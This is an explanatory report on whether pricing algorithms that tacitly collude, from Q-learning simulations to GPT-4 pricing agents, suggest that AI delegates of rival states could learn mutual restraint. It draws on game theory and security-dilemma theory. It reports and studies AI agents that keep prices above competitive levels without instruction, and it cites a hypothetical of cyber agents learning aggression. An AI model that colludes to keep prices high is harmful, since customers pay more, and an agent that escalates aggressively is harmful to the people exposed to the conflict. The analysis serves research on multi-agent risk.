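# Whether tacit collusion among pricing algorithms is evidence of restraint between rival states

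## The question and the ideas it rests on

Two sellers of the same product can keep their prices high without communicating or making an agreement. Each could win customers by charging a little less, but neither does, because each expects the other to punish a price cut with one of its own, leaving both earning less than before. Economists call this tacit collusion. Two hostile states can be in a similar position. Each could gain an edge by building more missiles, but both may leave their arsenals as they are because each expects the other to build more in reply.

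Whether tacit collusion among pricing algorithms is evidence of restraint between rival states has become a practical question, because software now sets prices and may come to make strategic choices as well. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes a simulated market in which two copies of a simple learning algorithm learned by trial and error that it was profitable to answer a price cut with a far larger one. The mutual threat of a price war then kept prices up. Governments may in time rely on AI delegates, AI systems that choose moves for a state or firm and faithfully pursue the aims it gives them. If pricing algorithms can learn restraint on their own, perhaps the delegates of rival states could too, or those of firms racing each other to a new technology.

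The word "collusion" is a little misleading, because the sellers need not have colluded in any legal sense, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department. Economists use the word because the resulting prices can look like those of a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes the sellers as observing and matching one another's moves.

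High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion. The benchmark is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its profit in a single round, taking its rivals' prices as given. In a market with few sellers, that price may already be well above cost even though no seller fears punishment, and Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish this case from tacit collusion. The same distinction applies to arms. A state is holding back in the relevant sense only if it would build bombers were it not for the response it expects. A state that builds none because it cannot afford them or sees no use for them does not meet this condition.

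### How a threat of punishment can sustain restraint

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. A seller cheats by undercutting its rival, and a state cheats by arming while the other holds back. The table gives one side's payoff for each combination of moves, in arbitrary units.

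| | Rival holds back | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 1 |

Played once, the game has a bleak solution. Since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, each side cheats and each gets 1. Repetition can change this. Write C for the payoff from mutual restraint, D for the payoff from cheating alone and P for the payoff from mutual punishment, when both cheat. Suppose each side follows a simple rule: hold back as long as the other has done so, and after any cheating, cheat for ever. How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one's. A player who keeps holding back gets

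C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats gets D once and P in every later round:

D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is worth keeping when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With D = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the discounted losses add up to 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2, which equals the gain.

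Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same threshold, δ = 1/2, for two sellers with identical goods and costs. Each seller earns half the collusive profit in every round by keeping to the high price, while one that undercuts it takes the whole profit for one round and then earns nothing in the price war that follows. They also express the threshold as an interest rate. If R is the rate per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), so restraint can survive unless R exceeds 100 per cent. Hardly any firm discounts the future that steeply between one price change and the next. For a state, the round may be much longer if it has to cover the time a rival needs to develop a weapon and the time the state needs to discover it.

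Ivaldi and colleagues set out two conditions that the punishment has to meet. It must hurt enough to deter cheating, and the victim must find it worthwhile to carry out once the cheating has happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second condition always holds because cheating is the best reply to cheating. Harsher punishments, such as a price war that pushes profits below their normal level, also hurt the punisher, so a rival may doubt that the victim will carry them out. The derivation also assumes that the victim notices the cheating before the next round and can still reply, which a decisive attack would prevent. It further assumes that neither side can foresee a last round. Nobody can punish cheating in a last round, so both sides would cheat. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

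Even with all of this in place, the condition shows only that restraint is possible. Permanent mutual cheating is stable at every value of δ, since neither side gains by being the only one to hold back, and for patient players many other patterns are stable too (game theorists call this result the folk theorem). Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the outcomes an industry could settle into but does not predict which one it will reach. The pricing experiments are interesting because they show which outcomes actual learners reach.

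### The security dilemma

The second body of ideas comes from the study of war. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that both may arm although neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Since none of them can ever feel entirely safe, each round of preparation leads to another.

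The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that people in the midst of a war see only the enemy's sins, but that long afterwards historians often find two parties who were each half in the right and were brought into conflict by a predicament. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, which he called "Hobbesian fear". Herz disagreed, as Nicholas Wheeler recounts in *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*.

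In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size threatened any state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis worked with two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which is named after a story of Rousseau's. In the stag hunt, hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so restraint is best if the other side is also restrained, and only fear of the other side gives a reason to cheat. When the game is applied to arms, each state's first choice is for both to disarm, followed by being armed alone, then an arms race, and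 finally being disarmed alone.

Which game two states are playing depends largely on what they want. A state that cares only about safety gains nothing from being armed alone that it would not have had from mutual disarmament, and it is in a stag hunt. A state that would use its advantage to seize territory or extract concessions has an offensive reason to cheat on top of the defensive one, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. From outside the two may be hard to tell apart, since both states arm. (If mutual cheating becomes the worst outcome for everyone, as in a ruinous war, Jervis has the game shift again, to Chicken, where each side tries to make the other back down.)

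A seller who undercuts a rival profits from it, at least for a while, so pricing is a prisoner's dilemma and the threat of punishment sustains high prices. In a stag hunt, D is smaller than C, so the right-hand side of the condition above is negative and every discount factor satisfies it. Restraint then requires confidence in the other side but no threat of punishment.

However, Jervis remarks that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be treated much like a stag hunt, and the numbers used earlier support this. If δ = 0.8 and each side chooses once, at the start, between the punishing rule described above and always cheating, the totals over all rounds are as follows.

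| | Rival holds back until cheated | Rival always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back until cheated** | 15 | 4 |
| **Always cheat** | 9 | 5 |

Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for each side, and distrust is the only reason to cheat. Little trust is needed, since a player does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in seven. But suppose the side that holds back while the other cheats gets −20 for that round instead of 0, as it might if a state could lose a province through a single breach. The threshold for δ stays at 0.5 because the formula doesn't include this payoff, but the confidence a player needs rises from one in seven to seven in nine.

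Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and it is the one thing the textbook condition for collusion leaves out. A seller whose rival undercuts it may lose only a week's sales. The comparison between prices and arms is weakest on this point, even leaving aside attacks that end the game altogether.

In other respects the two literatures agree surprisingly closely. Jervis's ways to ease the dilemma include inspection, which relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers, and breaking one large transaction into smaller ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept faith and loses little if it has not. He believed that states content with the existing order would fight each other much more often if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions. Ivaldi and colleagues, writing about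 sellers, list market transparency and frequent interaction among the factors that make collusion easier. These are nearly the same as Jervis's two remedies, which makes the comparison more than a loose analogy.

Jervis then identified two variables that determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. In the long run, if a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and an arms race slows. In the short run, if striking first with existing forces is better than absorbing a blow, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. The second variable is whether defensive weapons and postures can be distinguished from offensive ones. Where they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, who can infer something about its intentions from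 what it buys. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety must act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe enough |
| **The two can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

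In Jervis's account, Europe before the First World War came close to the first of these worlds, largely because its leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and saw strong reasons to move first once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence the advantage. Had the leaders known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Defence against nuclear weapons is impossible, but if each side can still retaliate after a first strike, attack makes no sense, and the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage. Of all the situations Jervis discusses, this one looks most like tacit collusion, because each side holds back on account of the reply it expects.

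Rosato (2026), by contrast, argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. The argument rests on structural realism, which explains how states behave by the lack of any authority above them. If Rosato is right, AI delegates could show restraint only by departing from the normal behaviour of great powers. On Jervis's view, the prospects for restraint depend on technology, geography and belief, and they could be good for one kind of weapon and poor for another. The argument from pricing algorithms is worth testing only if Jervis is at least partly right.

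### Great powers as an oligopoly

The comparison between states and firms is much older than pricing software. Kenneth Waltz used it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), one of the founding works of structural realism. Waltz argued that firms in a market and states in international politics, by looking after themselves, produce an order that none of them intended and that then constrains them all. Because the great powers are few, they resemble the firms in an oligopoly, an industry with a handful of large sellers. Waltz drew on economics to argue that small groups are more stable because their members can more easily watch each other and manage their affairs, and he concluded that the best number of great powers was two.

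Waltz also recognized a limit to his comparison between firms and states. Firms fend for themselves within limits that governments set, such as laws against shooting a competitor. States compete without those limits, so they can use methods that the law denies to firms. The comparison gives some support to the idea that a few great powers might restrain one another as a few sellers do, but it doesn't show whether they would learn to.

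### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting restraint from AI delegates can be set out like this:

1. Pricing algorithms that learn independently settle into tacit collusion.
2. They do so because they see each other's moves, interact frequently and punish cheating quickly.
3. Rivalry between states has these features, or would have them once AI delegates act for the states.
4. The delegates would find the restrained outcome and keep to it.

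Nobody appears to have made this whole argument in print, so this report assembles it from parts that others have supplied. Some of the vocabulary of collusion already appears in writing on international security. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" and treats competition versus collusion as one of the dilemmas facing states. But the proposed cartel is an explicit governance model, meant to separate military from civilian applications, rather than a form of tacit collusion.

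Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closer, since they include both conflict and collusion among AI agents in a single scheme, but they treat them as separate failures. They define conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion as cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where people want the agents to compete. They also warn that aligning each agent with the party it serves will not prevent conflict if the parties' interests diverge. An agent can therefore serve its party faithfully and still end up in conflict, so the fourth premise cannot rest on faithfulness alone.

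SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, gives a hypothetical example of AI agents learning aggression rather than restraint. If two states deployed agents for attack and defence in computer networks, the attacking agent might learn that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further, while the defending agent might learn that active defence works better than passive defence. The hope of restraint is also hypothetical, and both cases start from agents that learn which actions succeed. They differ in whether the agents also learn how their aggression will harm them later.

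Tacit collusion among sellers harms their customers, who pay higher prices. But two rival states that both refrain from arming may both be better off, since they spend less and face a smaller risk of war, so conduct that Hammond and colleagues count as a failure in a market would be a success between rival powers. A competition authority therefore has reason to worry when sellers can monitor each other closely, whereas arms control inspectors are there to make such monitoring possible. Other states may not share the benefit, since two great powers could come to an unspoken understanding that harms a weaker third.

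The argument depends heavily on the second premise because that premise is a claim about causes. Algorithms might keep prices high for a reason other than the threat of punishment, such as not yet having learned that undercutting is profitable. If so, finding that two states can see each other's actions clearly and retaliate quickly would give no reason to expect restraint from their delegates.

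## How pricing algorithms come to keep prices high

Most of the evidence for tacit collusion by software goes back to one simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of learning programs compete on price. They found that the programs ended up charging well above the competitive price and punished price cuts. Without the punishment, the high prices would not count as tacit collusion. Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed the high prices but disagree about the punishment, and much of that disagreement is about how the programs learn.

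### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. In the pricing game, the situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, and the action is the price to charge now. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds the program's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges that price in that situation and chooses as well as it can from then on.

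In every period the program goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for the prices that both sellers charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, which computer scientists call exploration, because it can learn nothing about a price it never tries.
3. It records its profit for the period, π, and moves to the row for the prices that the two sellers have just charged.
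4. It revises the one cell it has just used and leaves all the others as they were.

The revision follows a simple formula:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (π + δ × best value in the next row).

The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1 and determines how much a single experience changes the estimate. The discount factor, δ, has the same role as before.

A pricing program can learn to avoid price cuts even when they raise its immediate profit. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate the profits in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each seller earns 0.3375 per period when both charge the monopoly price, and a seller that drops to the competitive price while its rival stays put earns 0.3679. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, earning 0.3375 for ever is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. Suppose a program values keeping its price high at 6.75 and undercutting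 at 6.80. It undercuts and earns 0.3679, but the best value in its table for the situation that follows is only 6.20, because the rival tends to charge little after a price cut. With a learning rate of α = 0.15, its new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.72. That is less than 6.75, so next time the program keeps its price high.

If undercutting has a low value in the table, that is because it has led to poor profits in the past. The table doesn't represent the rival's intentions or a threat, so when economists write that such a program "expects" punishment, they can only mean that undercutting has acquired a low value in this way.

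A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy, under fairly mild conditions. When two programs learn from each other, each one's behaviour keeps changing while the other learns. No theorem guarantees that they will settle down, or that they will settle on good replies to each other, so researchers have to run simulations to find out.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

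Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices, from just below the competitive price (about 1.47, with a unit cost of 1) to just above the monopoly price (about 1.93). Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 possible prices in each situation, its table had 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. Nobody told the programs how demand worked or instructed them to collude, and they had no way to communicate.

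At first the programs chose prices entirely at random. The probability of a random choice then fell as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets the speed of the decline. At the setting the experimenters examined most closely, it was still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, running 1,000 sessions for each, and counted a session as finished once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point.

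They measured the result by the profit gain, the share of the distance from competitive profit (0) to joint monopoly profit (1) that the sellers achieve:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole range of settings. At the main setting, where it was 85 per cent, only a little over a quarter of the sessions ended with both sellers charging the same price period after period. In the rest, they charged unequal prices or moved through a short cycle of prices.

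To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters waited until a pair of programs had settled and then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival's cut was about 13 per cent, to 1.54, almost regardless of how deep the forced cut had been. The program that had been forced to undercut, now free to choose again, also charged a low price. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts lost money for the seller that made them, and the average loss was 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

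After a small cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues emphasize this because prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point would not first move further away from it. They also found that profits tended to be highest in the settings with the harshest reactions to a price cut (a correlation of 0.76).

Two controls support their reading. The first used programs without memory, which cannot react to a price cut and so cannot punish one. The exact competitive price was not among the 15, and rounding it up produces a profit gain of about 12 per cent by itself. The programs without memory gained only slightly more than that. The second control lowered δ to make the programs impatient. At δ = 0.35 the gain had fallen from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, roughly as the theory predicts, since in this market even the threat of permanent punishment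 can sustain the monopoly price only if δ is above about 0.40. But as δ dropped below 0.35 the gain crept up again, which the theory does not allow. The experimenters suspect that δ also affects how fast the programs revise their estimates.

Permanent punishment, the rule behind the usual textbook condition for restraint, never appeared in the simulations. This is because the programs explore by occasionally picking prices at random, so sooner or later one will undercut its rival by accident. If both followed the permanent rule, a single accident would start a price war that lasted until random exploration happened to lead them out of it together. Over hundreds of thousands of periods with many such accidents, only pairs that could resume high prices afterwards would keep earning well.

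Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, found a particularly simple rule of this kind in a market with six prices. The most successful programs learned what game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. If there are only two prices, a seller using this rule charges the high price when both sellers charged the same price in the last period, and the low price otherwise. When one seller undercuts the other, their prices differ, so both charge the low price in the next period. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price. The punishment lasts only one period, so an accident or a misreading does little lasting damage.

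The basic results have held up well. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original program in another language and found the same profit gains of 70 to 90 per cent and the same price war after a forced price cut. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had the sellers set prices in turn instead of at the same time. They often settled on collusive strategies when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they tended to fall into cycles in which prices fell gradually and then jumped back up, but the average price was still above the competitive one.

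### Learning that comes too late

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that this slowness was a problem, and den Boer and colleagues made it central to their criticism.

For a seller with δ = 0.95, one unit of profit earned 165 periods from now is worth about 0.0002 today, and everything earned after that adds less than a tenth of one per cent to the seller's total. The high prices take thousands of times longer than that to arrive, which is too late to matter to a firm that discounts at this rate. During the first 165 periods, the programs are still choosing prices at random almost all the time. They earn more than the competitive profit only because most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive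 price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the available prices on the competitive one, random pricing earned 22 per cent less than the competitive profit.

Much of this depends on the discount factor, δ. A value of 0.95 from one five-minute period to the next is far too low for a real firm. If prices change daily and the interest rate is 3.7 per cent a year, δ is about 0.9999. At 0.999975, the span that matters is about 400,000 periods, roughly as long as learning took under the fastest settings. But the learning does not simply carry over to these more patient sellers. In a version with only two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that strategies that included punishment disappeared as δ approached 1.

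Calvano and colleagues had already replied that profits start to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one. To test the second idea, they separated trained programs and paired them with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that was still tens of thousands of periods. Den Boer and colleagues add that a program cannot learn from a simulated market what real customers will pay.

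Their other main objection is that both sellers in the simulation run the same program, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. A firm might earn more with different software. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a standard rule that gradually shifts towards the prices that have earned the most and ignores the rival's past prices. At δ = 0.9999, measured on a scale like the profit gain but covering the whole discounted stream of profits, two Q-learning sellers got 0.49 each. When one of them switched to Exp3, it got 0.62 and the other got 0.26. *Artificial Collusion*, in the version published in 2026, concludes that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to achieve so much uniformity, in which case their collusion would no longer be tacit.

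These are strong reasons to doubt that Q-learning is driving up prices in actual shops. They count for less against the claim that independent learners can reach high prices at all, which the simulations do show. The requirement for matching software bears more directly on rival states, since they can hardly be relied on to run the same system with the same settings. (The number of trials is a problem for them too, as no state could learn this way outside a simulation.)

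### Punishment or incomplete learning

Programs can also arrive at high prices without any punishment. Calvano and colleagues pointed to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future still restricted output, which kept prices up. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses what have become the usual terms, calling collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices and spurious when the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

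The way the table works explains the failure. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three things that earlier research found to encourage it: little exploration, programs that update only the action they have just taken, and frequent periods in which both sellers do the same thing. Suppose two programs often happen to set low prices at the same time and high prices at the same time. Each then records poor profits for low prices and good profits for high ones. It rarely observes the profit from a low price while its rival's price is high, which is the one fact that would lead it to undercut.

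The remedy is to let a program calculate what it would have earned at other prices. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave short-sighted programs this ability, prices fell to the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that building in even the basic economic fact that customers buy less at higher prices substantially reduces collusion.

Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the programs in that study explored mechanically, while their own explored at random, and that random exploration leads to genuinely collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), they accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and examined how the rate and manner of exploration determine whether the collusion is genuine or spurious. Both sides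 therefore agree that spurious collusion exists, but disagree about whether the 2020 experiment is an instance of it.

Den Boer and colleagues showed that the reaction to a forced price cut cannot settle the matter. They constructed two strategies for a market with just a high and a low price. Seller A charges the low price only if it has just undercut B. Seller B charges the low price only if A has just undercut it. Starting from high prices, a forced cut by A produces this sequence:

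| Period | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High |
| 2 | Low | Low |
| 3 | High | High |

When A undercuts, the response looks just like punishment followed by forgiveness, and A loses money. But when B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price. B could undercut in every period without being punished, and its price stays high only because its strategy never includes undercutting. An experimenter who tested only undercutting by A would report that deterrence was working.

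With two prices there are only 256 possible pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could identify every pair their programs learned. In 41 per cent of 1,000 runs both sellers ended up with win-stay, lose-shift, and in a further 2.4 per cent both ended up with permanent punishment. In about 53 per cent, the sellers' strategies were not best replies to each other. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so high prices were much more common than strategies that could defend them.

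The case with 15 prices has far too many strategies to list. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, instead trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market, switched off the learning and studied how the trained programs behaved. They found the familiar pattern after a forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent of them. However, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In nine pairs out of ten, all 225 situations led back to the same long-run prices, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed nearly the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation.

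Neither observation rules out punishment. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices, upwards as well as downwards, is odd but consistent with the theory, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede. Their calculation of what the best possible cheater could earn is stronger evidence against the punishment explanation. They held one program's behaviour fixed and computed the most profitable plan against it, allowing for repeated undercutting and the rival's reactions. On average such a plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program was getting, and both programs were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The reaction to a price cut was enough to deter a single cut followed by a return to normal, but it would not have deterred a seller that planned its cheating well. Prices stayed high because neither program tried a better plan while it was still exploring,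 and neither tried new plans after it stopped.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Calvano and colleagues, who found that both programs played best replies along their usual path in about half the sessions at their main setting. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent, and they concluded that even a smart opponent would gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier check covered only one-step changes of plan. But in their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues describe a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which ought to include longer plans. Some of the gap may come from the training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few to resolve the disagreement.

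Other tests suggest that what the programs learn is tied to one partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning still off. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. They also tested the programs against a hand-written opponent that punished any undercutting permanently. Of 2,048 trained programs, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programs had never met such an opponent and had hardly any experience of the situations it put them in. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud resumed training for one program in a colluding pair and left the other unchanged. The retrained program learned to exploit its partner.

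The best remaining evidence for genuine collusion is the pair of controls from 2020. Making the algorithms less patient, by lowering δ, cut the profit gain from over 80 per cent to 16, and removing their memory nearly abolished it. Both results are hard to explain if prices were high only because the algorithms failed to explore. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who worked only at δ = 0.95, do not explain them. Changing δ affects learning as well as incentives, so the first control is not clean, but it does suggest that the later cost of a price cut plays some part in keeping prices up. On the present evidence, that cost is probably not large enough to stop a competent cheater.

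### Language model agents

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no information about pricing, a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it presumably about pricing and competition. Firms have begun to use such models to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether language model agents would collude in Calvano and colleagues' market without the long training that Q-learning programs need.

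Two sellers each used a separate copy of GPT-4 to set prices for 300 periods. In every period the model received its unit cost, a ceiling on sensible prices, and a record of the last 100 periods with both sellers' prices but only its own sales and profit. It then explained its reasoning, wrote plans and insights that it would receive in the next period, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation, or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

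Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to experiment with risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, prices and profits were above the competitive level under both versions. Prices were markedly higher under the first version, sometimes above what a monopolist would have chosen, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked models with the first version whether undercutting usually sells more, they consistently answered that it does, so the extra information in the second version does not explain the difference.

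At the midpoint of their settings, the Q-learning programs needed on average more than 2,000 times as many periods as these 300. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results when they added random noise, gave the sellers unequal demand, had them use different pricing agents, or used a much newer model, GPT-5.2. The objections about time and identical software are therefore much weaker here.

The models' notes give some clues about why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were measured as closer in meaning to "avoid a price war" than to "start a price war", and about 60 per cent of the 221 came from the version of the instructions that led to higher prices. This is only a correlation, and it rests on a tiny fraction of the text.

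But researchers can rerun a simulation from an earlier moment with one thing changed, which they can't do in a laboratory session with people. They returned to each of periods 2 to 13 in every run and replaced one model's notes with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war. They tested three such sentences on each seller in all 42 runs, making 3,024 trials. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up over cost. The increase was 0.058 under the instructions that had produced lower prices and 0.020 under the others, perhaps because models given those other instructions were already behaving as if they had been warned.

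So written concern about price wars raises prices, but it accounts for far less than the whole gap between those prices and the competitive price. Fish and colleagues also found that the models tended to respond to a competitor's low price by lowering their own, a reaction that faded over several periods. The reaction was stronger under the instructions that led to higher prices. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but it was observed in ordinary play, and den Boer and colleagues' example shows how little such patterns can prove. Calculating the best way to cheat against these agents, as was done for the Q-learning programs, would be more informative.

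Both sets of instructions gave the model the same goal, long-run profit, and both would seem harmless to most readers. Yet profits were close to monopoly level under one set and considerably lower under the other. This matters for AI delegates in general, because how much restraint they show depends partly on phrases whose effect the writer may not foresee.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study covers German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu compared stations before and after they appeared to have adopted it. According to Werner, they found that margins rose in local markets with two or three sellers as both rivals came to use an algorithm. Werner's own laboratory results were similar. In markets with two sellers, prices were higher when algorithms ran both firms than when people did, while markets with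 one algorithm and one person were much like those with two people.

The software is proprietary, so nobody outside the firms can inspect its strategy or make it cut a price to see what follows. Higher margins could have other causes. The software may predict demand better, although we would then expect a station to benefit even before its rival adopted the software. Klein describes another possibility, from work by Brown and MacKay. If one firm's software can reprice faster than its competitor's, the slower firm may set a high price because it knows the faster one will follow. Prices then rise without either firm punishing the other for price cuts.

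Later studies have similar findings and similar limits. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This association across firms does not show that their programs were reacting to each other. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) mentions evidence that links shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in the United States. Those landlords used the same product, and a supplier that serves several competitors can raise all their prices without any independent learning. The petrol stations remain the closest real counterpart to the simulations.

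### What the first premise supports

The first premise was that pricing algorithms that learn independently settle into tacit collusion. It is well established, at least in simulated markets, that they can arrive at high prices without communicating or being instructed to collude. It is less clear that prices stay high because undercutting would be punished, as the definition of tacit collusion requires. For Q-learning programs, a simple price cut usually does lose more than it earns, but prices seem to stay high as much because the programs did not try cheating as because cheating would have been punished.

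The distinction makes little difference to customers in a market, but it would matter a great deal between hostile states. General staffs and intelligence services spend much of their time looking for advantages that the other side has overlooked, and an AI delegate that faithfully pursued its state's aims would look for them too. Restraint that depends on neither side having searched properly would therefore not last long.

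The language model agents offer better support for the wider argument. They reach high prices quickly and depend less on one familiar partner, and an experiment has shown that written concern about retaliation makes them more restrained. But the measured effect is small, and changing a few phrases in the instructions changed the outcome substantially. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that some AI agents, acting separately, will hold back from competing when a rival could respond in kind, partly because of the prospect of retaliation.

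## Whether rivals can see each other's moves

A player can punish cheating only if it detects the cheating. Detection was rarely a problem in the pricing experiments, because each program received the other's exact price after every period, a condition game theorists call perfect monitoring.

In many markets, firms see less of what their rivals do. Under imperfect public monitoring, players cannot observe each other's moves, but they all see the same noisy signal of them. Athey and Bagwell describe the standard example, in which firms do not know how much their rivals produce and see only the market price, which also moves with demand. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal and does not know what the others have seen. A supplier whose rivals give secret discounts may notice only that its own orders have dropped. The economist George Stigler raised this problem in 1964 with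 secret price cuts in mind, and Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analysed a version in which firms hide their prices but know how much each of them sells.

When a seller posts a price on a website, rivals can see the whole move as soon as it takes effect, and the seller's intentions make no difference to them. A weapons programme, by contrast, may stay hidden for years, and the factory that houses it may also make civilian goods. Even a visible weapon doesn't reveal its owner's intentions if it would serve equally well for attack and defence. States also rely largely on their own intelligence services and keep the findings secret, so their monitoring is private as well as imperfect.

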